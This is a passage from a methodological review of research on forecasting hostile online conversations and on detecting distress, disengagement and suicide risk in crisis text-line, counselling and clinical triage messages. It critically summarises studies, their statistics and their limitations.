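As with CRAFT, the models that warned well in advance also raised many false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B warned earliest but was hardly better than guessing. Its F1 was 67.0, while flagging every conversation in a balanced collection scores 66.7. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan found that GPT-4o also flagged too many conversations, classifying 73.6% of those from Wikipedia as derailing when only half did.

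Larger models cost much more and were not always more accurate. Llama 3.1 405B cost seven times as much as the 70B version and was less accurate. Olpadkar and colleagues found that the full-size versions of GPT-4o and Claude scored one to three F1 points higher than the smaller versions, at roughly ten times the cost. All these models date from 2024, so the prices and accuracies are out of date, but it is worth checking whether newer models also raise too many alarms.

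The models often wrongly treated passion as a sign of hostility. In one Wikipedia discussion, editors argued about whether to mention screenshots of exit polls that nobody could verify, and one drew a long comparison with the belief that Jesus was the son of God. GPT-4o predicted a personal attack, but the discussion stayed civil. The models also missed disputes that began politely and gradually turned hostile.

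### Training on one site and forecasting on another

A small community may have too few past quarrels to train a model, so it would help if a model trained on another community worked there. In August 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested whether models using their speech-act method carry over in this way, using the Wikipedia and extended Reddit collections and the GitHub threads from the March study. They also measured how much the sites differ in vocabulary and meaning. GitHub, with its jargon and code, differed most from the other two, though it was slightly closer to Wikipedia than to Reddit.

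Besides the model described earlier, which combines the text with speech acts, the researchers built one that uses speech acts alone. It estimates the probability of each of 51 acts for every comment and forecasts from these numbers. The table compares both models with a standard language model. Scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Guessing would score 23 on GitHub and 50 on the other sites.

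| Trained on | Tested on | Standard model | Text with speech acts | Speech acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GitHub | 57.2 | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia | GitHub | 41.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit | GitHub | 42.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| GitHub | Wikipedia | 59.1 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| GitHub | Reddit | 56.3 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Reddit | Wikipedia | 65.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Wikipedia | Reddit | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.9 |

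The standard model's score fell about 15 points on GitHub when its training data came from another site. The score of the model that used only speech acts barely fell, which suggests that much of the standard model's loss comes from differences in vocabulary. Speech acts made little difference for transfer between Wikipedia and Reddit, whose language is more alike. The GitHub test set has only about 40 toxic threads, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance, but the gains of 10 to 15 points over the standard model are less likely to be.

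Trained on all 11,802 Reddit conversations, the mixed model did no better on GitHub than the models without speech acts. The model that used only speech acts held up better, so more training data from a different site doesn't necessarily help.

The thresholds that worked for yes-or-no predictions on GitHub worked poorly on Reddit. With them, the models trained on GitHub had an average F1 over the two classes of between 34 and 36, while giving every conversation the same answer would score 33. A community that borrows a model would therefore still need some labelled conversations of its own to set the threshold.

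### Tone or form of address?

The best evidence for emotional tone comes from *Toxicity Ahead*, where Imran and colleagues removed one step of the prompt at a time. The full prompt caught 137 of the 159 toxic threads, with 8 false alarms. Removing the step that tracks tone caused the largest loss, with 123 threads caught and 14 false alarms. Without the step on rhetorical strategies, such as pointed questions and hedges, the prompt caught 128, with 8 false alarms. The difference between these last two results is small, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. The prompt without the tone step also still included an instruction to look for shifts in tone as a source of tension. The toxic threads had been chosen for their early incivility, so they offered more tonal cues than a typical thread would.

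Evidence that the way people address each other can help predict hostility comes from more than one site. Second-person wording preceded attacks on Wikipedia and toxic comments on GitHub, while simple measures of sentiment did poorly on Wikipedia. Speech acts also carried over to GitHub better than the text did. But speech acts mix address with emotion, since the list that Yuan and colleagues used includes deploring and thanking as well as asking and disagreeing. Merging the 51 acts into 18 broader classes changed the results little and did not separate address from emotion.

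No study has tested whether the acts that express feelings carry over better than the others. One way to test this would be to train one model on Wikipedia with only those acts and another with only the rest, then compare the two on GitHub. Some sentences would still belong in both groups. When Joel tells Marta "You always do", he is both complaining and talking about her instead of the path.

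## Crisis text lines: how distress rises and falls within a conversation

Crisis text lines offer free counselling by text message. Researchers have studied one in particular, Crisis Text Line in the United States, which has supported more than 12 million conversations there since 2013. Its volunteers try to bring people "from a hot moment to a cool calm" (Crisis Text Line, 2026). The person who writes in, called a texter, first gets an automatic reply asking what the crisis is, and then a trained volunteer takes over. The two exchange 40 to 60 messages on average, according to Crisis Text Line's *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020), and agree on a plan for staying safe. About a quarter of conversations involve suicidal thoughts and under 1% need emergency services, according to the first issue of the magazine Interconnected.

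Unlike Marta and Joel, who started politely and might have gotten angrier, a person who texts a crisis line usually starts in distress, and the conversation succeeds if it ends more calmly. Low valence in the opening messages is not very informative, because almost all texters have it. It is more useful to know whether and when the scores rise, and whether a rise means that the person is any safer.

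### Scoring a texter's messages

*Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, 2025) describes BERT-EV, a program that Crisis Text Line's researchers built to measure how distress rises and falls within a conversation. It gives each message a valence from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), with 0.5 as neutral. The researchers had first tried VADER, a popular word-list program, but it often scored negative messages as positive. They illustrate the problem with made-up messages, which they also gave to Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model.

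| Message | VADER | BERT-EV | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel like everyone really cares about me." | 0.850 | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| "I feel like nobody really cares about me." | 0.850 | 0.335 | 0.0 |
| The texter is skipping classes and can't focus | 0.648 | 0.300 | 0.35 |
| The texter is going to "end this for good" | 0.720 | 0.332 | 0.0 |

BERT-EV detects the difference between "everyone" and "nobody", which VADER misses. But BERT-EV also rates the message about skipped classes as slightly worse than one that sounds like a suicide threat, because it measures how unpleasant the expressed emotion is, not the level of danger.

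BERT-EV is a version of the older language model BERT. The researchers trained it on 5,542 Facebook and Twitter posts with valence scores, plus 1,549 artificial messages. To make the artificial messages, they gave GPT-3.5 a word such as "failure" and asked for sentences that a 25-year-old in crisis might text, at a given reading level. They then gave each sentence the valence that a word list assigns to that one word, which brings back some of the weakness of word lists. For example, one training message begins "Feeling really lost and scared" and goes on to a prayer for strength, but its score is 0.6, which is mildly positive.

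To test the program, the researchers had people rate 385 Reddit messages, with a median of 80 raters per message. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two rankings agree on which message in each pair is more positive. BERT-EV scored 0.643, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 82% of the pairs in the same order as the raters. VADER scored 0.518, or about 76%. Llama scored 0.628 with its best prompt, so BERT-EV's advantage was very small, but BERT-EV ran about six times as fast. Speed matters because the service has to process millions of private messages on its own computers.

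For privacy reasons, the raters never saw a real crisis message. Tripodi and colleagues say that staff inside the organisation still need to check the scores on such messages by hand. The researchers also dropped 40 Reddit messages with inconsistent ratings, so the test leaves out some of the ambiguous wording that a program would encounter in practice.

### From scores to a trend

To judge whether a conversation has calmed down, Tripodi and colleagues use the Mann-Kendall test. It compares each of the texter's messages with every later one and calculates

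S = (number of pairs in which the score rises) − (number of pairs in which it falls)

Suppose a texter's five messages score 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50. Of the ten possible pairs, nine rise and one falls, so S is 8. Random scores would produce a trend at least this strong, up or down, about 8% of the time, so the improvement is not significant by the usual 5% standard. The test is strict, especially for short conversations, and it ignores the size of each change.

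The researchers applied it to 83,779 conversations with texters at imminent risk of suicide. In 59,400 of them, the texter and the counsellor worked out a safety plan. In the other 24,379, a supervisor decided that emergency services had to step in. Conversations that ended in a safety plan were more likely to have a significant upward trend. Significant downward trends were rare, at less than 1% of the total, and nearly all of them came from the emergency group.

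So the trend is related to an important outcome, but it would be a poor warning sign. Even if every downward trend came from the emergency group, a system that relied on them would catch fewer than 4% of the emergencies. The trend also covers the whole conversation, including the part after the outcome became clear. Texters are likely to sound better just after agreeing to a safety plan, and worse after learning that the police or an ambulance may come. Some of the difference may therefore result from the outcome, which means it wouldn't help predict it.

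Tripodi and colleagues hope to use the scores to judge what counsellors write. If a texter's valence goes from 0.25 to 0.40 after a counsellor's message, that message might have helped, and with enough examples the service could learn which techniques to teach. They propose this as future work and have not yet shown that it works. They say they don't want software making decisions in live conversations, but suggest that supervisors could use real-time scores to see where a counsellor needs support. *Multilingual Natural Language Processing for Clinical Research* (Tripodi, Buda and colleagues, May 2026) describes adapting such a model to Spanish.

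### Grief, turn by turn

A single trend per conversation hides most of what happens between one message and the next. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, looked more closely at 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, all with texters who identified themselves as Black or African American. A small language model read each message together with the five before it and chose one of 37 emotions, a list that social work researchers had compiled from real conversations. A word list then supplied a valence v for the emotion, and the researchers defined distress as

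d = 1 − v

"Hopeless" has a valence of 0.060, which makes its distress 0.940, while "hopeful" has a distress of 0.053. Some conversions are odd. "Longing" counts as a positive emotion, with a valence of 0.604, though a grieving person usually longs for someone who has died. The label "self", which combines self-doubt with self-awareness, also counts as positive and makes up 4.7% of the texters' messages.

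After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84.1% of the time and positive 14.9% of the time. At that rate, a run of negative messages lasts about six on average. These runs are long partly because negative messages are so common. The published rates imply that roughly 67% of the texters' messages are negative, so a negative message raises the chance that the next one is negative from 67% to 84%. But the specific emotion changed about 64% of the time, for instance from hopelessness to worthlessness.

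These figures also depend on whether the model was given the earlier messages as context. In a preliminary comparison, negative emotion persisted 84.8% of the time with context and 68.4% without it. The share of texters who ended on a positive emotion was 63.7% with context and 37.6% without. Gong and colleagues prefer the version with context because isolated messages are easy to misread and their labels change erratically. That is reasonable, but the context includes the volunteer's messages, 46% of which the model labelled "hopeful". When a texter answers a hopeful message with a bare "ok", the model may be labelling the texter hopeful because the volunteer was. The labels with context matched human labels 30.2% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those without, though the people had labelled the messages without context.

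In the main analysis, 90.9% of texters started with a negative emotion and 70.9% ended with a positive one. The researchers stretched or compressed each conversation's sequence of distress scores to 20 points, then had a program sort the resulting curves into five groups by shape. In one group, distress eased early. In two others it eased only near the end, and one of these had higher average distress. In the fourth, distress was also high but fell steadily, and in the fifth, which the researchers call unresolved, it stayed high. Each group contained between 19% and 22% of the conversations, so the average curve describes few of them well. The five groups aren't necessarily natural types of grief conversation, because the researchers chose the number of groups themselves. Conversations in which two language models played the texter and the volunteer were less varied, with 64% falling into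 the unresolved group, partly because of how the researchers had set them to end.

The model also mislabelled some messages in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. One texter wrote of feeling alone, of having to hide it from the children, and of a son who was about the only person who understood. The model labelled this "hopeful" because the son understood. Gong and colleagues say that labels on such messages are likely to be unreliable, but argue that the overall patterns hold because another program identified only about 6% of the texts as probably African American Language. That argument may be enough for a study of averages, but in a live system the same mistake would make a message about loneliness look like a sign of recovery.

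### Getting worse before getting better

Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, found that many people sound worse before they sound better. They studied 6,207 first-time sessions at Open Up, a text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. GPT-4 labelled each of the help-seeker's messages as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The researchers divided each session into five parts with equal numbers of messages and averaged the labels in each part. They used a statistical model to group sessions with similar curves, and three groups fitted the data best.

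Sentiment dipped and then rebounded in 63.1% of sessions, improved steadily in 18.9%, and deteriorated in 18.0%. Fu and colleagues give one example of each pattern.

| Part of the session | Steady improvement | Deterioration | Dip, then rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.778 | −0.667 | −0.750 |
| 2 | −0.556 | −0.714 | −1.000 |
| 3 | −0.556 | −0.833 | −1.000 |
| 4 | −0.111 | −0.857 | −0.400 |
| 5 | −0.111 | −0.857 | 0.600 |

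The session that deteriorated started with the best score, and the session that ended most happily had the worst score halfway through. A monitor that raised an alarm at the lowest score, or at the steepest early fall, would have flagged the person who was about to recover. Fu and colleagues suggest that people sound negative early in a session because they are talking through their problems, and that they benefit from the counselling later.

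A dip also makes the Mann-Kendall test misleading. On these five averages, S is 8 for the steady session and only 5 for the one that rebounded, although the person in the rebounding session ended in a much better mood.

The people whose sentiment deteriorated were more likely than the rebound group to have reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm beforehand, with odds 1.28 times as high. Their odds of leaving early, without saying goodbye, were 9.76 times as high. If 20% of the rebound group left this way, for example, about 71% of the deterioration group would have done so.

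Fu and colleagues think that early departure may be a sign of dissatisfaction, and that counsellors who spotted a decline in time could change their approach. Leaving early could also create the decline. Suppose the person in the last column had left after part 3. Only the fall from −0.75 to −1 would remain, and the method would divide those messages into five new parts. The curve would fall and then stay flat, which is how Fu and colleagues describe the deterioration group, so some of its members may have left before the rebound.

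*Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* (Mazzer, Curll and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler method, counting words in 6,618 chats, and found a similar fall in distress. Words for distress, such as "hard", "bad" and "down", fell from an average of 3.64 in the first third of a chat to 1.70 in the last. Words related to suicide fell from 1.93 to 1.08. The counts aren't adjusted for length, so they would also fall if people wrote shorter messages towards the end. The suicide list also includes words such as "safe", so a promise to stay safe counts the same way as a threat.

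Positive words also became slightly rarer. Mazzer and colleagues suggest that people may start out hopeful because they have just decided to get help, and that most contact a helpline to escape a terrible feeling, not to become cheerful. They advise against judging a service by positive emotion. A single valence score can't distinguish a drop in negative emotion from a rise in positive emotion, because fewer negative words and more positive words both raise it.

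### When the reply matters most

A counsellor needs to know during a session when the next reply could change the outcome. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, call these pivotal moments and look for them by simulating replies, much as Kim and colleagues did to delay alarms on ChangeMyView. The outcome Nguyen and colleagues forecast is whether the texter will leave before the conversation is over.

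After each message from the texter, a language model trained on 10,000 Crisis Text Line conversations writes ten replies that the counsellor might send. A second model estimates the probability that the texter will leave after each reply. The pivotal score is the variance of these estimates, or their average squared distance from their mean:

PIV = Var[P(texter leaves | conversation so far, simulated reply)]

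In an invented example with four replies instead of ten, a texter writes that she doesn't know what to do any more. Her estimated probability of leaving is 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on the reply. The mean is 0.50, and the squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, so the variance is 0.05. Another texter writes that he has already tried everything. His estimates are 0.68, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, with a variance of 0.0002. According to the model, he is more likely to leave, but the counsellor's choice of reply matters far more for her.

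The forecasts were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is slightly better than the best models do on ChangeMyView, but the task was easier in one respect. The researchers included only conversations that ended with the texter leaving or with a survey answer saying that the counsellor had helped, which excluded outcomes in between. They cut the last three turns so that the model couldn't just recognise a goodbye. The model used only the text, without emotion scores, so its accuracy is only weak evidence of how much emotion contributes.

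Counsellors took 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal tenth. Their replies were about equally long, so typing doesn't explain the extra 7.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues take the delay as a sign that counsellors also felt these moments mattered. When they measured only how varied the simulated replies were, without forecasting the outcome, the difference shrank to 2 seconds and was not statistically significant. But an upsetting or complicated message may take longer to read whether or not the outcome depends on the answer.

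After pivotal moments, the estimated risk of leaving tended to fall in conversations that ended well and rise in the others. Some difference of this kind is expected from any forecast that is better than chance, because its estimates move towards the true outcome as the conversation goes on, most visibly where they change most. The difference could also mean that good counsellors handle such moments well, but the researchers measured the change only after the texter had written again, so it also reflects whatever the texter did. They do not claim that the counsellors' replies caused the outcomes.

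Whether a moment is pivotal is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. In one low-scoring message, which the researchers paraphrased for privacy, the texter says they have been "planning to do this for at least a week". If that refers to suicide, the message is very serious, but its score is low because the forecast hardly depends on which of the likely replies the counsellor sends.

### Does a calmer ending mean less danger?

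Most of this work rests on the hope that better sentiment means a person is better off. One problem is that people tend to say thank you out of politeness at the end of a conversation, even an unhelpful one, and *EMPATH* gives "gratitude" a valence of 0.922. A texter who sends nine hopeless messages followed by "thanks for your time" moves from negative to positive sentiment. A trend test across all ten messages would not find this one change significant, but a comparison of the first and last emotions counts it as a recovery.

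*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) compared Crisis Text Line sessions after which texters said they felt better with sessions after which they felt the same or worse. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, sentiment became more positive in both groups, so a rise in sentiment doesn't prove that a session helped. Politeness may partly explain this result.

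Excluding people who leave early causes a different distortion. Suppose 100 texters start with a valence of 0.2. Sixty stay and finish at 0.6, while forty leave with no change. The average improvement is 0.4 among those who stayed but 0.24 among everyone. The published studies exclude many short contacts. Mazzer and colleagues kept only chats with at least ten messages from the person seeking help, about a third of the total, and Fu and colleagues discarded 67% of the original sessions as too brief. Many of the people excluded may never have meant to start a conversation, but others may have given up on one.

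In a conference poster from Crisis Text Line, *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions*, Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) report that slow response times and short messages from the texter help predict who will leave a conversation, so emotion may not be the best guide. They have yet to separate the reasons for leaving. A texter who goes silent may feel worse, may feel better, or may have been interrupted.

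The course of a session also depends on which counsellor answers. Althoff (2016) notes in slides about the 2016 study that the service assigned conversations more or less at random, so the successful counsellors didn't just get easier cases. Texters rated about 75% of conversations positively with the 40 more successful counsellors and about 50% with the 40 less successful. Some of that gap may be luck, because some counsellors had as few as 15 rated conversations, and a success rate based on 15 is typically off by about 12 percentage points. Even so, distress could follow quite different courses in two people who send the same opening messages, which limits how well anyone can forecast from those messages alone.

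This also makes it risky to judge counsellors by the texter's next message. In the grief conversations, distress tended to fall after volunteers gave information or suggestions, and to rise slightly after they asked questions or restated what the texter had said. Gong and colleagues warn against concluding that questions are harmful, because questions often lead people to reveal more of what is troubling them. Suggestions may also come later, when the texter is already calmer. A counsellor trained to improve the score of the texter's next message could learn to avoid asking about suicide.

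None of these studies tracked which texters harmed themselves after the session, although predicting suicide risk would require that information. *Identifying Latent Classes of Repeat Crisis Line Users* (Madeira, Buda and colleagues, 2026) describes repeat texters at Crisis Text Line as a large, high-risk group. In Hong Kong, 38.3% of the first-time users contacted the service again, and those whose sentiment had improved steadily were somewhat more likely to do so than those whose sentiment had dipped and rebounded. They may have returned because the first session helped, or because they were in distress again.

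## Clinical triage: finding the urgent message and the person at risk

Many services receive more messages than their staff can answer promptly, so they have to triage them, deciding which to open first. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, note that the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of its chats and 56% of its text messages in 2020. Many services answer messages in the order they arrive, so a patient who is thinking of suicide may wait behind one who wants to reschedule an appointment.

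The researchers built a triage system for Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online to more than 200,000 patients. Fewer than 1% of its patients' messages concern a crisis. Missing one is worse than raising a false alarm, but the specialists cannot read everything. The researchers therefore asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would check to avoid one miss, and the group settled on 20. If p is the probability that a message concerns a crisis, an alarm is then worthwhile when

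20p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The threshold in the finished system was lower still, at 1%. Such a difference can arise when a model's probabilities are not quite accurate.

### Two steps and a specialist

Every ten minutes, the system collected patients' new messages and filtered them for 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible". A logistic regression model then scored each matching message based on its words and phrases of up to five words. If the score exceeded the threshold, the system posted the message in a chat channel, where crisis specialists read it and marked the alarm as right or wrong. A crisis could be suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence. Ambiguous messages also counted, so an expression of emotion such as "I'm so depressed" could be enough.

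The filter would have been a poor alarm by itself, because only about 5% of the messages it let through concerned a crisis. *Network-based prediction of the disclosure of ideation about self-harm and suicide* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2022) lists typical mistakes of keyword matching at Open Up, the Hong Kong counselling service. Keyword matching wrongly flags people who deny having suicidal thoughts, describe a friend's, recall a nightmare, or use a figure of speech, such as saying they wanted to kill themselves every time they saw English.

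In October 2022, Cerebral's system processed 102,471 patient messages with 98% recall and 66% precision. It raised roughly 25 alarms a day, about nine of them false. It flagged only about 0.3% of the harmless messages, while the best forecasting model on ChangeMyView flagged 34% of the calm conversations. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. Cerebral's system detects something the patient has already written, so it can be precise even though crises are rare.

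The recall figure is probably somewhat too high, because specialists read only the flagged messages and a missed crisis was counted only if other staff reported it. The published numbers also conflict. One table lists 28 crisis messages that the word filter stopped, but the error analysis mentions four, including one with the phrase "tired of being alive". If 28 is correct, recall was about 93%.

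The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was between 8 and 13 minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for the system to process and post the message, and specialists usually needed a minute or less. Previously, response times had averaged more than nine hours. A few very slow replies can push an average far above the median, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but that alone cannot account for such a large improvement. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure whether faster responses led to fewer hospital visits. They report that a similar system at Crisis Text Line cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

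The model scores each message separately, without access to the patient's earlier messages, so it cannot use changes in the patient's emotions over time. An earlier test provides weak evidence that this history might help. When the test included messages that patients had sent in the seven days before a recorded crisis, the system did much worse, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.98 in live use, and wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless messages. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that messages from the days before a crisis already resemble crisis messages. One patient's message, "I used to want things, now I don't want anything", did not count as a crisis.

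If that is right, some warning signs appear days ahead. But only about 29% of the harmless messages the researchers labelled came from the search around recorded crises. The rest came from a random sample, so the explanation can't account for the whole drop.

Later work has replaced the simple model with large language models, though much of it still assesses one text at a time. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well GPT-4 and clinicians predicted current and future crises from what patients wrote when they signed up for treatment. *Between Help and Harm* tests whether language models can sort single messages into six kinds of crisis.

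A more capable model doesn't guarantee reliable triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in February 2026, tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 14 descriptions of patients who had suicidal thoughts. The chatbot showed a banner with a crisis line's number for only four. Another test used two versions of a description of a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking an overdose. The patient's statement and the danger were the same in both, but one version included normal test results. The chatbot showed a crisis message in all 16 responses to the version without test results, and in none of the 16 responses to the version with them.

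### Plans and feelings on an Israeli hotline

Once someone opens a chat, the volunteer has to judge how much danger the person is in. Sahar, an Israeli hotline, offers anonymous chat support in Hebrew and Arabic. It handles more than 50,000 chats a year, according to *CARE* (2026), which describes a language model intended to support its counsellors.

Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, studied 3,309 Sahar chats with people at risk of suicide. They labelled 312 chats as imminent risk because the volunteer and an on-call professional had judged an attempt likely within hours or days and had involved the police or the child protection bureau. The label therefore reflects a judgement made during the chat, not whether an attempt followed. In the other 2,997 chats, the person had expressed suicidal thoughts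 without urgent intent.

A program counted phrases from 38 lists, one for each psychological factor, and a logistic regression model used the counts to tell the two groups apart. The model's AUC was 0.69. It found 49% of the imminent cases, and 47% of its alarms were correct. These results are too weak for a hotline to rely on, but the odds ratios in the table show how different factors were related to imminent risk. A ratio above 1 means that more phrases for that factor went with higher odds of imminent risk, and a ratio below 1 means that they went with lower odds.

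| Phrases about | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| A specific plan and the intent to carry it out | 1.77 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.30 |
| Tolerance of pain | 1.21 |
| Rigid thinking | 1.19 |
| Loneliness | 1.16 |
| Emotional pain | 0.87 |
| Irritability | 0.82 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.81 |

Explicit statements were the strongest sign of imminent risk, while several kinds of negative emotion were signs that risk was not imminent. Levi-Belz and colleagues think that people with long-standing suicidal thoughts tend to describe their suffering, whereas people in immediate danger report what they are about to do or have just done. A valence score would miss this distinction and might even rank the people in immediate danger as lower risk.

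Hotline procedure probably exaggerates how important plans are in predicting imminent risk. When someone mentions a specific plan, the volunteer usually has to alert the supervisor, who may call the police, and that call puts the chat in the imminent group. The model may therefore have partly learned the hotline's rules. But suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted imminent risk, even though they do not routinely trigger a rescue.

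The strongest signs appeared early. After a quarter of the chat, or about nine minutes of an average session, the odds ratio was already 1.56 for a plan with intent and 1.33 for suicidal thoughts. Rigid thinking mattered most around the middle, and a feeling of being trapped was still a sign 70% of the way through. The recall and precision above are for complete chats. These associations at each point don't show how many of the 312 people a hotline could have identified after nine minutes.

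Other services also find it harder to judge how much danger suicidal people are in than to identify them. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. The model recognised conversations without suicidal content with an AUC of 0.96. It was less accurate at separating suicidal thoughts (0.85) from more advanced danger, such as a chosen method or an attempt (0.87). Explicit references to methods and injuries helped distinguish the most serious group, as did features of style such as absolute words.

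### Why the end of a chat is easier to classify

In a companion study of Sahar, *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) used phrase counts to predict which of 17,564 Hebrew chats contained an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts (3,097 did). The AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for imminent risk. Emotion was also more useful than it was for predicting imminent risk. Phrases about hopelessness and earlier suicide attempts were the strongest predictors in both men and women.

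A similar method on the same hotline can therefore score well or poorly depending on how "risk" is defined. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports the same problem in Levantine Arabic telephone calls, where performance varied substantially with the definition of the outcome and the choice of language model.

Grimland and colleagues repeated the analysis after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each chat. Most odds ratios rose over the course of the chat, as in these examples.

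| Share of the chat | Loneliness, women | Not belonging, men | Depression, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.06 | not significant |
| 40% | 1.04 | 1.06 | not significant |
| 60% | 1.05 | 1.07 | not significant |
| 80% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.03 |

The researchers explain the pattern in these columns by saying that people disclose their most serious thoughts gradually, so the later text contains more of what was true from the start. Counts from a longer text are also less erratic, which makes any real association easier to find. The columns therefore don't necessarily show people getting worse during the chat.

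The definition of the outcome adds to the effect. A chat belongs to the risk group if the person mentions suicidal thoughts at any point. They may not have done so in the first 20% of the text. By the end they have, and the volunteer has probably responded by asking about earlier attempts and how hopeless the person feels, which produces more of the phrases that the program counts. As more of the text is included, the program gradually shifts from forecasting the disclosure to detecting it. The increases are also small, and for men's sense of not belonging, the first and last estimates have overlapping margins of error.

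Xu and colleagues came closer to a real forecast by leaving out the disclosure itself. They divided sessions at Open Up into blocks of ten messages from the help-seeker. Their program had to distinguish the block just before the first explicit mention of self-harm or suicide from blocks that preceded no such mention. It used a network of 5,000 words, with links between words that occur together or have similar meanings, and calculated how far apart two blocks are:

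s = b − (l₁ + l₂)/2

Here b is the average number of steps in the network between the words of one block and those of the other, and l₁ and l₂ are the averages within each block. If words are on average 2.0 steps apart within one block, 2.2 within the other and 2.4 between the two blocks, s is 0.3.

Blocks just before a disclosure were closer to the explicit blocks than other blocks were, with an average distance of 0.23 compared with 0.30. The AUC was 0.79. The word "exhausted" brought blocks closer, but so did drug abuse, so the signal combines emotion with subject matter. The method doesn't measure whether distress is rising.

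The larger obstacle is that people often mention suicide before there is enough conversation to forecast from. Of the 4,583 sessions with an explicit mention, 3,415 (74.5%) had one within the person's first ten messages, and the researchers had to exclude them. A service needs a fast detector for these people because they disclose so early.

### Alert and Confirm

In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) designed a test that covers both the first hint of a crisis and its disclosure. They had GPT-5 rewrite real Reddit posts as dialogues of about 15 turns between the poster and someone such as a friend, therapist or doctor. Their instructions varied how early the crisis became clear. Four mental health professionals then labelled 600 dialogues turn by turn.

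An Alert marks the first ambiguous sign of a possible crisis, and a Confirm marks the later turn where the kind of crisis becomes explicit. There are seven kinds, including active and passive suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence, and each label also indicates whether the problem is ongoing or past. When a patient tells a doctor that bandages are rubbing on their legs and that some of the cuts are fresh, the professionals give an Alert because the patient has not yet said what caused the cuts.

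The models labelled each of the user's turns, given the earlier dialogue and their own previous labels. The table shows F1 scores across all labels, out of 100. In the first column, a label counts only if it is on the right turn. In the second, it can be anywhere in the dialogue. The third uses the same rule as the second but leaves out the Alerts.

| Model | Exact turn | Whole dialogue | Confirm labels only |
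|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.9 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1 | 68.6 | 73.9 |
| Byun and colleagues' own model | 51.3 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9 | 67.0 | 73.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.2 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 63.4 | 70.6 |

Byun and colleagues summarise the results as ranging from the mid-40s to the high 60s, though some weaker models scored only about 31 on the exact turn. They trained their own model, a version of Qwen3-32B, on other dialogues written by GPT-5, so its training material is unusually similar to the test.

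Alerts were the hardest labels for every model. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave no label to 127 of the 237 alerts. Gemini missed 99 and named a specific crisis too early in another 58. Naming a crisis too early may matter less in practice than in the score. Five of the six models shown in the bandage example immediately labelled it as self-harm, which a doctor might also suspect. Other models raised far too many alarms, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which flagged 24.5% of the turns that had no label.

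The exact-turn score is also strict, because it counts a label that is one turn late as wrong. The professionals often disagreed about the turns with a crisis label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.51 and 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer models now exist, but the boundary would be just as ambiguous for them.

Even a perfect model often could not have given an early warning, because only 203 of the 417 dialogues with a Confirm (49%) also had an Alert. That share depends partly on how GPT-5 wrote the dialogues, so it can't be used as an estimate for real conversations, but it is consistent with the Hong Kong sessions, in which most disclosures came at the start.

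### Calm messages from people at high risk

Some of the messages the models missed express little distress. One person writes, "I'm officially 100 days clean today." The professionals gave this an Alert for a past crisis, since it implies earlier self-harm, but all six models shown gave it no label. Another person asks whether old, healed scars still itch, and only Gemini linked this to self-harm. Such messages may be rarer in this test than in real conversations, because GPT-5 was instructed to write "emotionally vivid" dialogues.

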